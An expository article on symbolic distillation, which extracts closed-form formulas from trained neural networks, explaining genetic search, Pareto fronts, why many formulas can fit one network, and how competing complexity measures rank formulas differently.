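# Choosing Among the Many Formulas That Fit a Trained Neural Network

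## How a formula is extracted from a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The trained network often predicts well, but nobody can look at thousands or billions of weights and see how the output depends on the input. Symbolic distillation is an attempt to recover that dependence in readable form by approximating the network, or one of its parts, with a short closed-form expression. Such an expression fits on a line and uses only ordinary operations such as addition, multiplication and exponentials. An expression fitted to a network's inputs and outputs is called a distilled formula.

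Researchers distil networks for different purposes. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained networks on simulated particles and recovered many of the force laws behind the simulations. *PRISM-UDE* (2026) uses a formula for speed, because the network that corrects its transistor model is too slow to run at every step of a circuit simulation. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, look for inputs that make a control system violate its safety specification, and their optimiser works much better with an explicit expression than with a network. They accept that distillation loses some accuracy, and they check every suspected violation on the original system. A formula needed only for speed just has to match the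 network, while one offered as an account of what the network learned must meet a higher standard.

### Choosing a target and recording it

The first decision is what to distil. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) turns the procedure into a software package and lets users apply it to a single layer of a larger network, a whole model from end to end, or a model's behaviour near one data point.

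Fitting a formula to one part of the network at a time can make an impossible search feasible. Cranmer and colleagues give an example in which the true relationship chains together two unknown functions, and finding either one alone means searching a billion formulas. Finding both at once means searching every pair, 10<sup>18</sup> in all. If a network has already learned the two functions in separate parts, two searches of a billion formulas each are enough.

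Next the researcher feeds sample inputs through the network and records what goes into the chosen part and what comes out. Anyone with the trained network can generate more data by querying it again. In *The Degeneracy Distillery*, Makinen, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) did this with networks that learn better coordinates for the parameters of scientific models. On one test problem they drew about 2,000 new points for the formula search, compared with about 250 in the validation set from an earlier stage, and they found that such extra sampling was the most consistent way to help the search converge. The recorded pairs constrain the formula only within the range of inputs the researcher queried, called the sampled domain.

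### Trees, operators and constants

Once the pairs of inputs and outputs are recorded, the network is no longer used. The remaining step is to search for a formula that reproduces the outputs from the inputs.

Ordinary regression starts from a formula whose shape someone has already fixed, a straight line for instance, and finds the best constants for it. Symbolic regression searches over the shape as well. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (2026) draws the same contrast with polynomial regression, which never leaves one class of functions. To search over shapes, a program needs a way to store and edit them, and the usual one is the expression tree. The rule for turning Celsius into Fahrenheit, 1.8x + 32, makes this tree:

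```
        +
       / \
      ×   32
     / \
  1.8   x
```

The tree has operations at its branching points and variables and constants at its tips. A program evaluates the formula from the bottom up, multiplying 1.8 by x and then adding 32. The tree has five nodes: +, ×, 1.8, x and 32. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, uses this count as the default complexity measure in PySR, an open-source symbolic regression program that SymTorch also relies on. Trees are also convenient because replacing any branch with another still produces a formula.

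The operator set is the list of functions and operations the search may use to build a formula, and the researcher chooses it before the search begins. *PRISM-UDE* uses the four arithmetic operations, the logarithm, the exponential and the square root. Tan and colleagues use addition, multiplication, the reciprocal, the sine and the exponential by default. A search can never return a sine with the first set or a logarithm with the second, whatever the network computes. Cranmer recommends operators that specialists in the field already know how to read, such as exponentials in epidemiology, where they stand for growth and decay, or Bessel functions in some parts of physics. This is sensible advice, though it builds a guess about the answer into the search.

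There are finitely many formulas up to any given size that contain only variables, operators and whole numbers, and a computer could try all the small ones. Allowing constants to be any real number makes the possibilities uncountable. PySR therefore searches for a formula's shape and uses a standard numerical optimiser to tune the constants inside it, much as ordinary regression would.

### How a genetic search finds candidates

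Even ignoring constants, the number of possible trees grows exponentially with their depth. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) notes that the search problem is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method for solving it is known. Most of the work above therefore uses genetic programming, which evolves formulas through a process loosely modeled on natural selection.

In Cranmer's description of PySR, the search starts with several separate populations of small random formulas. To choose a parent, the program draws a dozen formulas at random from one population and ranks them by fitness, which combines accuracy with a penalty on sizes that have become too common in the population. It usually picks the fittest, but occasionally picks a lower-ranked one. It then copies the parent and makes a random change to the copy, which is called mutation. For example, a mutation of 1.8x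 + 32 might change the plus to a minus, change 1.8 to 1.9, or replace the branch 1.8x with x. Less often, the program chooses two parents and swaps a branch of one for a branch of the other, which is called crossover. The new formula replaces the oldest member of the population rather than the worst, to keep the population from settling too early on one kind of formula.

After many such rounds, the program simplifies each formula algebraically and tunes its constants. The program delays simplification because doing it earlier could remove expressions that lead to useful ones. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, so simplification would delete it, but one mutation could turn it into x·x − x·y, which may fit the data. Formulas also occasionally migrate between populations.

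*AutoSR* (2026) lists several other kinds of search, including SINDy, which picks a few terms from a library fixed in advance, and AI Feynman, which breaks a problem into pieces by looking for symmetries and separable parts. Genetic methods remain highly competitive on the standard benchmarks, according to *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*. They are random, so two runs on the same data can produce different formulas.

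### The list that comes back

A search of this kind returns a list of formulas. The PySR documentation shows one such list from a small demonstration that doesn't involve a neural network. The data are 100 points computed from the formula 2.5382 cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5, where x₀ and x₃ are two of five inputs. The loss is the average squared error.

| Complexity (nodes) | Loss | Formula |
|---|---|---|
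| 1 | 42.354 | 4.432 |
| 3 | 3.437 | x₀² |
| 5 | 3.358 | x₀² − 0.281 |
| 6 | 1.368 | x₀² + cos(x₃) |
| 8 | 0.246 | x₀² + 2.457 cos(x₃) |
| 10 | 0.000 | x₀² + 2.538 (cos(x₃) − 0.197) |

These six rows form a Pareto front, so getting a smaller error than a given row offers means accepting a longer formula. A candidate belongs on the front if no other candidate is at least as simple and at least as accurate, and better on one of the two. There is no row with seven nodes because no seven-node candidate was more accurate than the six-node one. The front includes only formulas that this run tried, so a better one may exist.

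The last row has no error because the data came from a formula. A network's outputs will rarely match a short formula exactly, and the front then tends to flatten out without a natural stopping point. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) found this in *Automated discovery of symbolic laws governing skill acquisition from naturally occurring data*, when they distilled a network trained on practice records from Lumosity, an online cognitive-training platform. For each of six skills, the error fell little beyond a certain complexity. They focused on the best formula that used a single input feature.

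Other methods use different selection rules. PySR marks one row automatically, by default using a score that rewards a large drop in error for little added complexity. *PRISM-UDE* picks the simplest candidate whose loss is within a fixed tolerance of the best. Makinen and colleagues use an information-theoretic criterion that also penalizes finely tuned constants. Kötz and colleagues simulate the system with each of the leading candidates and keep the one whose trajectories are closest to the target. These rules can pick different rows from the same front.

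### Agreement with the network and agreement with the world

There are two ways to grade the formula that comes out. One compares it with the network and the other compares it with whatever the network was supposed to predict. The first is fidelity. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines it, for a network f that outputs a probability and a simpler stand-in g, through the average squared disagreement

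$$D_{\mu}(g,f) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\left[(g(X)-f(X))^2\right],$$

where μ is the distribution of inputs over which the average runs. Lower values mean higher fidelity. Observed outcomes appear nowhere in the expression. The distribution μ does, so a statement about fidelity is incomplete until it names the inputs.

A formula can match its network closely and still predict the data poorly, and it can also predict better than the network it came from. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear formulas that tracked a network's output closely but predicted worse than the network, and in some cases worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. Cranmer and colleagues found the reverse in a cosmology problem, predicting how much excess matter surrounds a clump of dark matter. They held back the densest fifth of the clumps, trained a network on the rest and distilled it into a formula.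 On the training clumps, the network's average error was 0.0634 and the formula's was 0.0811. On the held-out dense clumps, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's to 0.0892.

That is a good result for astronomy, but it means the formula describes the network poorly, at least for dense clumps, because two predictors whose average absolute errors on the same cases differ by 0.053 must themselves differ by at least 0.053 on average. After the search, Cranmer and colleagues also retuned the formula's constants to the original data, so only the formula's shape came from the network.

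A study from July 2026 shows how easily the two grades blur. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, for the probability that various statements would turn out true. The statements came from 254 yes-or-no questions on Manifold Markets, a forecasting site that uses play money. Douven then trained a small network to merge the 15 probabilities into one. To find out what the network had learned, Douven fitted formulas to its predictions on 196 questions, in 50 independent runs of the search. The simplest formula on the front that Douven judged useful was

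$$\sigma(p_{\text{Gemini Pro}} - p_{\text{Claude Haiku}}),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In words: take Gemini Pro's probability, subtract Claude Haiku's, and lean towards "yes" if the difference is positive. The other 13 models play no part.

Douven graded this formula using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, and someone who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25. On the 203 questions for which both models had given a probability, the formula scored 0.231 and a plain average of all the models scored 0.265. On 94 "clean" questions, which resolved after every model's training data ended, the formula scored 0.243 and a network of the same design scored 0.264.

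Douven takes the formula's success with only two models as a strong indication that the benefit of merging forecasts comes from a few models with complementary errors. The scores support this less strongly than they appear to. Since the difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, the formula can only give answers between about 0.27 and 0.73, so it can never be confidently wrong. Some of its lead may come from this caution, as its score of 0.243 is barely better than the score for answering 0.5 to every question. The 0.264 it is compared with also comes from a different network than the one Douven distilled. The network that scored 0.264 was trained on 160 older questions, whereas the distilled network was retrained on the larger set, which included up to 48 of the 94 clean questions.

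All these scores measure how well the formula agrees with the world. Douven gives no figure for how closely it follows the network it came from, and rightly states that no claim about forecasting performance depends on how closely it does. But the study also uses the formula to help characterise what the network learned, and for that purpose a reader would first want to know how faithful the formula is to the network. Other results from the same search suggest that the two-model formula leaves a lot out. Eight of the 15 language models appeared in all 50 runs, and eleven appeared in more than half. A longer formula from the same search would have included many more models and given a rather different picture of the network.

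So any distilled formula leaves two questions. The first is why this formula was reported, when the search offered others and a different operator set or selection rule might have produced still more. The second is what the formula shows about the network. *AutoSR* warns that neither a low error nor a short expression is enough to show that a formula means what its discoverer hopes, and the warning applies equally when the formula is distilled from a network.

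## Why many formulas fit the same network

Several formulas can fit one network for four reasons. The same function can be written in many ways. Two different functions can give nearly the same outputs over the range of inputs a researcher sampled. A quantity inside the network may have no fixed coordinates, so networks with identical predictions can represent it differently. The search may also miss a better formula. Distinguishing these reasons is useful because the obvious remedy, querying the network more often, solves only part of the problem.

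### One function in several forms

Suppose part of a network doubles its input. A formula search that allows one adjustable constant θ could return θx with θ = 2, or x/θ with θ = 0.5. The two formulas give the same output for every x, so we can't use data to choose between them.

Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, list several ways that different formulas can express the same function. Reordering a sum or expanding a product changes the expression tree but not the function. Swapping the names of two constants turns θ₀ + θ₁x into θ₁ + θ₀x, which describes the same straight lines. A constant can also be written in different forms. Once the search has tuned θ, exp(θ)·x and θ²·x are both x times a positive number.

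Most of the trees a search has to work through are duplicates, which express the same formula as another tree. Bartlett and colleagues counted 5.2 million valid trees of up to ten nodes using one input variable, adjustable constants and six operations. These trees express only 134,234 distinct formulas, or about 39 trees for each. Their software misses some duplicates, so the real ratio is higher.

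How a formula is written matters mainly because selection rules usually penalise length. In SymTorch's tutorial *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, the list of candidates at one point included a formula of complexity 23 containing 1/(1/log r). When the program next printed the list, the same formula had plain log r in that place, a complexity of 21 and exactly the same error. Bartlett and colleagues met the problem with the standard equation for the expansion of the universe, which contains a cube. Their search could build the cube only as x·x·x, which gave the equation nine nodes, whereas writing it as x³ takes seven. The shorter form moved the equation from 39th to 38th place among the formulas fitted to one dataset, and from 37th to 34th on another.

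These duplicates do little harm once somebody recognises them, since they all describe the same function. (Two networks can also compute one function by different internal steps, which no formula fitted to inputs and outputs alone can tell apart.)

### Functions that agree where the network was sampled

The sine function and the cubic x − x³/6 are nearly equal near zero. The cubic is the first two terms of the sine's Taylor series, an infinite sum of powers of x that equals the sine. Between −1 and 1, the two functions differ most at the endpoints, by about 0.008. At x = 3, the sine is about 0.14 and the cubic is −1.5.

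A search would find a closer fit than this because it tunes the constants to the sampled range. The cubic 0.9975x − 0.1565x³ stays within about 0.0005 of the sine between −1 and 1, but it is hardly any better outside that range.

| x | sin x | x − x³/6 | 0.9975x − 0.1565x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.667 | 0.743 |
| 3 | 0.141 | −1.500 | −1.233 |

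A network trained on examples of the sine between −1 and 1 will learn it only approximately. If its errors reach 0.001, the network may well be closer to the tuned cubic than to the sine, and even a perfectly run search would then rank the cubic as more accurate. That ranking would be correct for the network, but it would reflect small accidents of training. If the researcher left the sine out of the operator set, the search will return something like a cubic anyway.

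Bartlett and colleagues ran into a real case of near-coincidence, though with astronomical data in place of a network. They looked for a formula for the universe's expansion rate as a function of redshift, z, which measures how much the expansion has stretched the light from a distant object. Higher redshifts correspond to earlier times. In the standard model, the square of the expansion rate is θ₀ + θ₁x³, where x = 1 + z. The formula that came first on a set of 1,590 supernovae was θ₀xˣ. (The ranking used description length, which counts the information needed to state a formula and its remaining errors.)

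The reason becomes clear from expanding both formulas around the present day, z = 0. If matter makes up one third of the universe's energy, they are, as multiples of today's squared rate,

$$1 + z + z^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}z^3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 + z + z^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}z^3 + \dots$$

When the standard equation and xˣ (with x = 1 + z) are expanded in powers of the redshift z, their first three terms almost match, because the measured share of matter is about 0.315, close to a third. Most of the supernovae have redshifts below 1, where nearly all of the 150 best formulas are practically indistinguishable. At z = 3, the standard equation gives a squared expansion rate about 21 times today's, while xˣ gives 256 times. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that the match at low redshift may be just a coincidence, which seems right, but a reader who saw only the winning formula could not tell.

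### Hidden quantities without fixed coordinates

Training compares the network's final output with known answers, which gives that output a definite meaning. Quantities inside the network often aren't compared with known answers, so their meaning isn't fixed in this way. This affects anyone who distils the network one part at a time.

Cranmer and colleagues recovered force laws from graph networks, which treat each particle as a node and each pair of particles as a connection. One part of the network, the edge model, takes the properties of two particles and outputs a short list of numbers called a message. The network adds up all the messages arriving at a particle, and a second part, the node model, uses the sum to predict that particle's acceleration. This closely resembles Newtonian mechanics, where one adds up the forces on a particle and divides by its mass. However, training only measures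 error in the predicted accelerations, so the messages need not equal the forces.

Take a network whose messages are exactly the true forces, with components F<sub>x</sub> and F<sub>y</sub>. A second network could send F<sub>x</sub> + F<sub>y</sub> and F<sub>x</sub> − F<sub>y</sub> instead. Its node model would receive the totals of these two quantities, and could recover the total F<sub>x</sub> by taking half their sum and the total F<sub>y</sub> by taking half their difference. Both networks would predict the same accelerations. The trick works for any invertible matrix A, because transforming the forces and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then transforming:

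$$\sum_k A\,\mathbf{F}_k = A\sum_k \mathbf{F}_k.$$

There is also an argument in the other direction, which Cranmer and colleagues introduced and Tan and colleagues set out again. Let g be the rule by which the node model turns an incoming message into a force. For a particle with one neighbour, g must turn one message into one force. For a particle with two neighbours, it must turn the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces, so

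$$g(\mathbf{m}_1+\mathbf{m}_2)=g(\mathbf{m}_1)+g(\mathbf{m}_2).$$

That makes g linear. If messages have as many components as forces, g also has an inverse, so every message is a linear transformation of the true force. This reasoning depends on the same node model working for any number of neighbours. In Tan and colleagues' simulations, every particle always had three neighbours, so each message could also include a constant offset, since the node model can subtract three times the offset at the end.

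The formulas show the effect plainly. For a spring with a natural length of 1, the force between two particles is (1/r − 1) times the vector (Δx, Δy), where r is the distance between them and Δx and Δy are the differences in their positions. Tan and colleagues obtained this formula for the first component of the message, with constants rounded here:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{r}-0.9995\right)(1.856\,\Delta x+0.886\,\Delta y)+0.032.$$

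The factor 1/r − 1 is the spring law, and it stays the same for any matrix A. The numbers 1.856 and 0.886 come from one row of A, so they are specific to this network and unrelated to the spring law. The SymTorch tutorial trained another network on the same spring, and that network's first message mixed Δx and Δy in a ratio of about 1 to 0.7, compared with 1 to 0.48 here.

Besides changing constants, the ambiguity can remove a variable. The gravity-like force in these simulations is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the mass of the particle receiving the message. To get the acceleration, the network must divide by m₁, either before or after it adds the messages. Tan and colleagues found that m₁ was missing from their formulas for this force, one of which was m₂(Δx + Δy + 0.435)/r³. They point out that an edge model that outputs accelerations is mathematically equivalent to one that outputs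 forces. Anyone who took the formula for the force law would wrongly conclude that the force doesn't depend on the receiving particle's mass.

Networks with larger messages have still more freedom. Cranmer and colleagues gave some networks messages of 100 components and restricted others to the two or three components a force has. They then measured how well a linear combination of the true forces could reproduce the components that varied most, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no fit. The restricted networks scored at least 0.947 on all eight simulations listed, while the unrestricted ones scored at most 0.036. Yet when Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison, the two kinds of network predicted accelerations about equally well, with average errors of 0.26 and 0.25 for a 1/r force. Comparing predictive accuracy therefore would not show which network's messages could be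 read as forces.

Arbitrary coordinates can also make a short law longer. Tan and colleagues trained a network on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations, after re-expressing its three variables as ten. The network had to find three coordinates and learn the equations in those. The first Lorenz equation is just 10 times the difference between two variables, but the first distilled equation, multiplied out, has five terms in which variables are squared or multiplied together. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to the arbitrary coordinates and to the network's imperfect grasp of the dynamics. The second and third distilled equations also contain products of three variables. These must come from errors in the network or in the search, because the Lorenz equations never multiply more than two variables together and a linear change of coordinates cannot alter that.

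### Candidates the search missed

A genetic search tries only some of the possible formulas, so nobody can tell from its output whether it missed a better one. Bartlett and colleagues avoid this problem with exhaustive symbolic regression, which first lists every tree shape with a given number of nodes. There are four shapes with four nodes, for example, if each operation takes one or two inputs. The method then fills the nodes with variables, constants and operations in every permitted way, removes the duplicates it can recognise, and tunes the constants in the remaining formulas. Repeating this for each size gives the true Pareto front for the chosen operator set, provided the tuning of constants succeeds.

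Exhaustive search is slow because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their size. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, puts a typical run up to ten nodes at about 200 processor-hours, and estimates that even vastly more computing power would add only about one node. The published version also handles just one input variable, so it can't be used on most parts of most networks. Its main use here is to check how far to trust the programs that can handle larger problems.

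One such check used 100,000 points, free of noise, from a function whose identity the programs were not told. It was the standard normal curve, the bell curve of statistics. Desmond compares the exhaustive search with five other programs: PySR, DataModeler, FFX, QLattice and Operon. At complexity 7 the exhaustive search found

$$y = 0.3989 \times 0.6065^{\,x^2}.$$

The constants match 1/√(2π) and 1/√e to four digits, so this is the normal curve. Operon also found the curve, but only in a longer form with unnecessary constants, at complexity 11. The other four did not find it. According to Bartlett and colleagues, DataModeler eventually reached a comparable error, but with a much more complicated formula that was not a normal curve. Giving PySR and DataModeler ten hours instead of five made no difference.

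Desmond concludes that most symbolic regression programs fail even on very simple problems, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one curve. PySR and DataModeler also had no exponential operator in this test, so they had to build the curve from a constant raised to the power x². The usual form might have been easier to find. PySR did better on a second problem, 32 noisy measurements of the universe's expansion, where it matched the exhaustive search up to complexity 6. Beyond that, the formulas it missed made the data at most about seven times as probable as its own did, which is a modest loss. Still, the first test shows that a program can stay on the same answer for hours while missing a better seven-node formula.

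The SymTorch tutorial shows how much can depend on when a search stops. To save time, it ran 200 iterations instead of the recommended 7,000. For the second message component of its spring network, the best formula of complexity 12 used log r for more than four fifths of the run. Then the search found the correct factor, 1/r − 0.996, and the error at that complexity fell from 0.159 to 0.066. If the run had ended slightly earlier, the list of candidate formulas would not have included the spring law. The program selected a different formula as best, one that contained log r and a particle's mass, although the spring force does not depend on mass. This formula was longer but had a lower error, 0.028, so the search may have accurately fitted a briefly trained network that deviated from the law.

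### A complete search can still pick the wrong law

Exhaustive search checks every candidate formula up to a given size, but it doesn't help distinguish functions that take nearly the same values on the data, as a test on galaxies shows.

Astronomers can calculate the acceleration that a galaxy's visible matter should produce at some distance from its centre, and can infer the actual acceleration from how fast the galaxy rotates. The relation between the two is called the radial acceleration relation. At low accelerations, the actual acceleration is larger than visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute the excess to dark matter. A rival theory, modified Newtonian dynamics, changes the laws of motion or gravity, and predicts that at very low accelerations the actual acceleration is proportional to the square root of the calculated one. On a plot with logarithmic axes, that means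 a slope of 1/2, so the shape of the formula is directly relevant to the dispute.

Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, searched all formulas of up to nine nodes, some 22 million, using 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies. Few of the best ones had the predicted slope in the low-acceleration limit. Before counting this against the theory, they asked whether the search would have found the slope if the theory were true. They generated artificial data from a known law that obeys it,

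$$g_{\text{obs}}=\frac{g_{\text{bar}}}{1-\exp\!\left(-\sqrt{g_{\text{bar}}/g_0}\right)},$$

where g<sub>bar</sub> is the acceleration due to visible matter, g<sub>obs</sub> is the actual one and g₀ is a constant. The artificial data had the same number of points as the real data, at the same accelerations and with the same uncertainties. They combined ten such datasets to reduce the influence of chance.

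Fifteen formulas ranked above the law that had produced the data. All of the top ten had a slope close to 1/2 at the lowest acceleration in the data, but only two kept exactly that slope as the acceleration went on falling towards zero. With x for g<sub>bar</sub> in units of 10<sup>−10</sup> m/s², the winner was

$$0.0091+0.63x+\sqrt{x}.$$

The data go no lower than x = 0.0083, where the square root is 0.091, ten times the constant 0.0091, so the constant hardly matters. At much smaller x the constant dominates, and the formula levels off while the true law keeps falling. At x = 0.000001 the law gives 0.0011 and the formula gives 0.0101. The third-place formula had a smaller error, with a limiting slope of 0.49. The fourth-place formula had the right slope at low accelerations but grew faster than any power of x at high ones.

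Desmond and colleagues conclude that the galaxy data alone can neither establish the theory's law nor rule it out. They add that more measurements of the same kind would not rank the true law first, partly because some rivals were both simpler and slightly better fitting. With a perfect noise model, unlimited data should eventually favour the true law, but their noise model is approximate and slightly biased. They recommend measurements with smaller errors or, preferably, at lower accelerations.

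In a similar test with artificial data on the expansion of the universe, Bartlett and colleagues found that, with enough measurements, the standard equation could rank first. With errors of about 20%, as in the real data, this would take around 1,000 measurements, compared with the 32 available. Halving the errors cut the number to a few hundred. With errors of 5%, ten measurements were enough.

### What more samples and a wider range can settle

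Someone distilling a network has an advantage over an astronomer because a trained network normally returns the same output for the same input, and extra queries are easy to run. This helps with only some of the four problems.

| Why several formulas fit | More samples in the same range | Samples from a wider range |
|---|---|---|
| One function has several written forms | No help | No help |
| Different functions nearly agree on the samples | Helps if the samples were sparse or noisy | Usually separates them |
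| A hidden quantity has arbitrary coordinates | No help | No help |
| The search missed a better candidate | May help the search, with no guarantee | No reliable help |

Extra samples are best at distinguishing formulas that agree only at the sampled points. The formulas x and x + sin(πx) are equal at every whole number, but a single query at x = 0.5 tells them apart. Extra samples within the same range are much less useful for distinguishing the sine from its tuned cubic. They can show which formula is closer to the network, but when the network's errors are larger than the gap between the formulas, this is little evidence of which one the network was trained to reproduce.

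More data may not help when a search misses candidate formulas. In the normal-curve test, four of the programs failed even with 100,000 perfect data points. Makinen and colleagues found that extra sampling helped their searches converge, so it is worth trying, but a longer or more thorough search addresses the problem more directly.

Because the coordinates are arbitrary, researchers need information from outside the network. More queries would only give 1.856 and 0.886 to more decimal places. If researchers already know the forces, they can work out the matrix A by comparing the messages with them. Otherwise, they can restrict the size of the messages and rely only on features that every allowed transformation preserves, such as the factor 1/r − 1.

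Widening the range is the most powerful way to distinguish formulas that nearly coincide, but it has a limit peculiar to networks. It can show which function a network has learned only as far as the training data extend. A network trained between −1 and 1 will return a number for x = 3, but nothing in its training determined what that number should be. Cranmer and colleagues note that networks built from a common type of unit, the ReLU, extrapolate in straight lines. If such a network had learned the sine and continued straight on from x = 1 at the sine's slope there, its output at x = 3 would be about 1.9. The sine gives 0.14 and the cubic gives −1.5, so both formulas would badly mispredict the network's output, even though the sine produced its training data.

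## What counts as a simple formula

When several formulas fit a network about equally well, most researchers prefer the simplest. To identify it, they need a complexity measure, a rule that gives each formula a number for how complicated it is. Researchers use several measures, whose rankings differ so much that the most complicated formula under one can be the simplest under another.

### Counting the parts of the tree

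Node count, PySR's default measure, includes repeats, so x·x has three nodes. It is commonly used, and *GESR* (2026) uses it to compare formulas from rival search programs. Other measures are based on one feature of the tree. Tree depth is the number of nodes on the longest path from the top of the tree to a tip. Some researchers count only the variables. Counting only the constants makes sense if the concern is that the search has too many numbers to tune.

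Node count can also give different operators different weights. PySR gives every node a weight of 1 unless the user changes it. SymTorch's default weight for each sine or exponential is 3.

Expressional complexity adds up the sizes of all the subtrees in a formula's tree, counting one subtree for each node. For 1.8x + 32, the whole tree has five nodes, the branch 1.8x has three, and each of the three tips has one, which makes 5 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 11. A node deep in the tree belongs to many subtrees, so this measure penalises nesting. Vladislavleva (2008), in *Model-based Problem Solving through Symbolic Regression via Pareto Genetic Programming*, notes that at least two commercial programs use it, including DataModeler. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) calls this sum "expression complexity", but *SymbolNet* (2024) uses that name for plain node count, so the expression complexity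 of 1.8x + 32 is 11 in the first paper and 5 in the second.

### Taking the functions into account

Plain node count treats a sine as no more complicated than a plus sign. Kommenda, Beham and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity Measures for Multi-Objective Symbolic Regression*, object to this with a pair of examples. The formula exp(sin(√x)) has four nodes, while 7x² + 3x + 5 has nine (if one plus sign joins all three terms), yet most people would call the second one simpler. Their recursive measure starts at the tips of the tree and works upwards:

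- A constant has complexity 1 and a variable has complexity 2.
- For a sum or difference, add the complexities of the parts.
- For a product or quotient, add 1 to the complexity of each part, then multiply.
- A square squares the complexity of whatever is inside it, and a square root cubes it.
- A sine, cosine, tangent, exponential or logarithm raises 2 to the power of the complexity inside it.

The quadratic has complexity 17. In the other formula, the square root has complexity 2³ = 8, the sine 2⁸ = 256 and the exponential 2²⁵⁶, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. (Kommenda and colleagues print 65,536, which doesn't follow from their rule.) Even the six-node formula exp(sin(7x²)) has a complexity above the largest number a computer's standard format can hold. Burlacu, Kronberger and colleagues, in *Parsimony Measures in Multi-objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, had to replace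 infinite values with that largest number and then take logarithms.

Another approach measures how much the formula's output bends. *Order of nonlinearity as a complexity measure* (Vladislavleva, Smits and den Hertog, 2009) starts from polynomials. A polynomial's degree, or highest power, limits how often it can turn. A straight line has degree 1 and a parabola has degree 2. For any other smooth function, one can find the lowest degree at which a polynomial approximates it to a chosen precision.

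Doing this for whole formulas would be slow, so Vladislavleva's thesis calculates a formula's order step by step, starting from its constants and variables. A constant has order 0 and a variable has order 1. The order of a sum is the larger of its two parts' orders, and the order of a product is the two orders added together. For a function such as the sine, the order is the argument's order multiplied by the degree of the polynomial needed to approximate the function over the range of values the argument takes.

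For x between 0 and 4 and a precision of one millionth, sin(exp x) has an order of nonlinearity of 10 × 43 = 430. Approximating the exponential takes a polynomial of degree 10. The exponential's values run from 1 to about 55, and the sine goes through more than eight full cycles over that range, so approximating it takes degree 43. The order for exp(sin x) is only 9 × 7 = 63, because the sine takes degree 9 and its values stay between −0.76 and 1, where degree 7 is enough for the exponential.

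These numbers are overestimates. For example, a single polynomial of degree 76 would approximate sin(exp x) to the same precision. The numbers also depend on how the formula is written. For x between 1 and 2, x/x has order 6, although it equals the constant 1, which has order 0. Vladislavleva intends the overestimation, and also the dependence on form, because it pushes the search towards simplified expressions. The order also depends on the range of x, so sampling the network over a wider range can raise a formula's order without changing the formula.

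The table applies seven measures to four formulas. The orders of nonlinearity are for x between 0 and 4.

| Measure | x(x + 3) + 2 | sin x + exp x | exp(sin x) | sin(exp x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node count | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tree depth | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Number of constants | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expressional complexity | 19 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Node count with SymTorch's weights | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
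| Recursive measure | 13 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Order of nonlinearity | 2 | 10 | 63 | 430 |

The quadratic in the first column is the most complicated of the four formulas by node count and the simplest by order of nonlinearity. The formula sin x + exp x is the simplest by the recursive measure and the most complicated by SymTorch's weights. Only the order of nonlinearity distinguishes the last two formulas, even though exp(sin x) rises and falls gently while sin(exp x) oscillates faster and faster as x increases.

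The measure also affects which formulas the search finds, because a genetic search is usually designed to keep complexity down as it runs. Kommenda and colleagues ran the same search on nine problems with four measures, 50 times each, and took the most accurate formula from every run. One problem had the true formula 30x₁x₃/((x₁ − 10)x₂²), which has 12 nodes. All four measures led to nearly perfect fits, but the formulas averaged 21 nodes when the search minimised node count, 23 with expressional complexity, 47 with the recursive measure and 86 when it counted only variables. On most problems the differences in accuracy were not significant. The recursive measure did best where the true formula was fairly simple, and it failed to produce good fits on the most complicated problems.

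### The operator set sets prices too

A researcher's choice of operators affects a function's measured complexity, even when the complexity measure stays the same. In Desmond's example, tan x has two nodes if the operator set includes tangent. If the set includes only sine, cosine and division, the same function must be written as sin x / cos x, which has five nodes.

With SymTorch's default operators (+, ×, 1/x, sine and exponential) and complexity weights, 1/x has a complexity of 2, x·x has 3 and 1/x² has 4. The defaults don't include subtraction, so x − y must be written as x + (−1)·y, which raises its complexity from 3 to 5. Cosine must be written as a shifted sine, sin(x + 1.571), with a complexity of 6, and the most direct way to write tan x has a complexity of 12. Square roots and logarithms can't be expressed with these operators.

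The defaults therefore favour ratios of polynomials, which are formulas made from sums, products and reciprocals. That suits the spring and inverse-power forces in Tan and colleagues' simulations, but it would be much less suitable for a network that had learned a logarithm. The extra penalty for sines is mild. For the network trained on a sine in the previous section, sin x has a complexity of 4, and the competing cubic, written as x(a + b·x·x), has a complexity of 9. The cubic would be the simpler formula only if the weight on the sine were above 8.

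Reciprocals are cheap however wildly they behave. Tan and colleagues distilled the way a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, multiplies two three-digit numbers, and report the formula

$$x_1\left(x_0+\frac{1}{1.66-31.3\sin x_0}\right).$$

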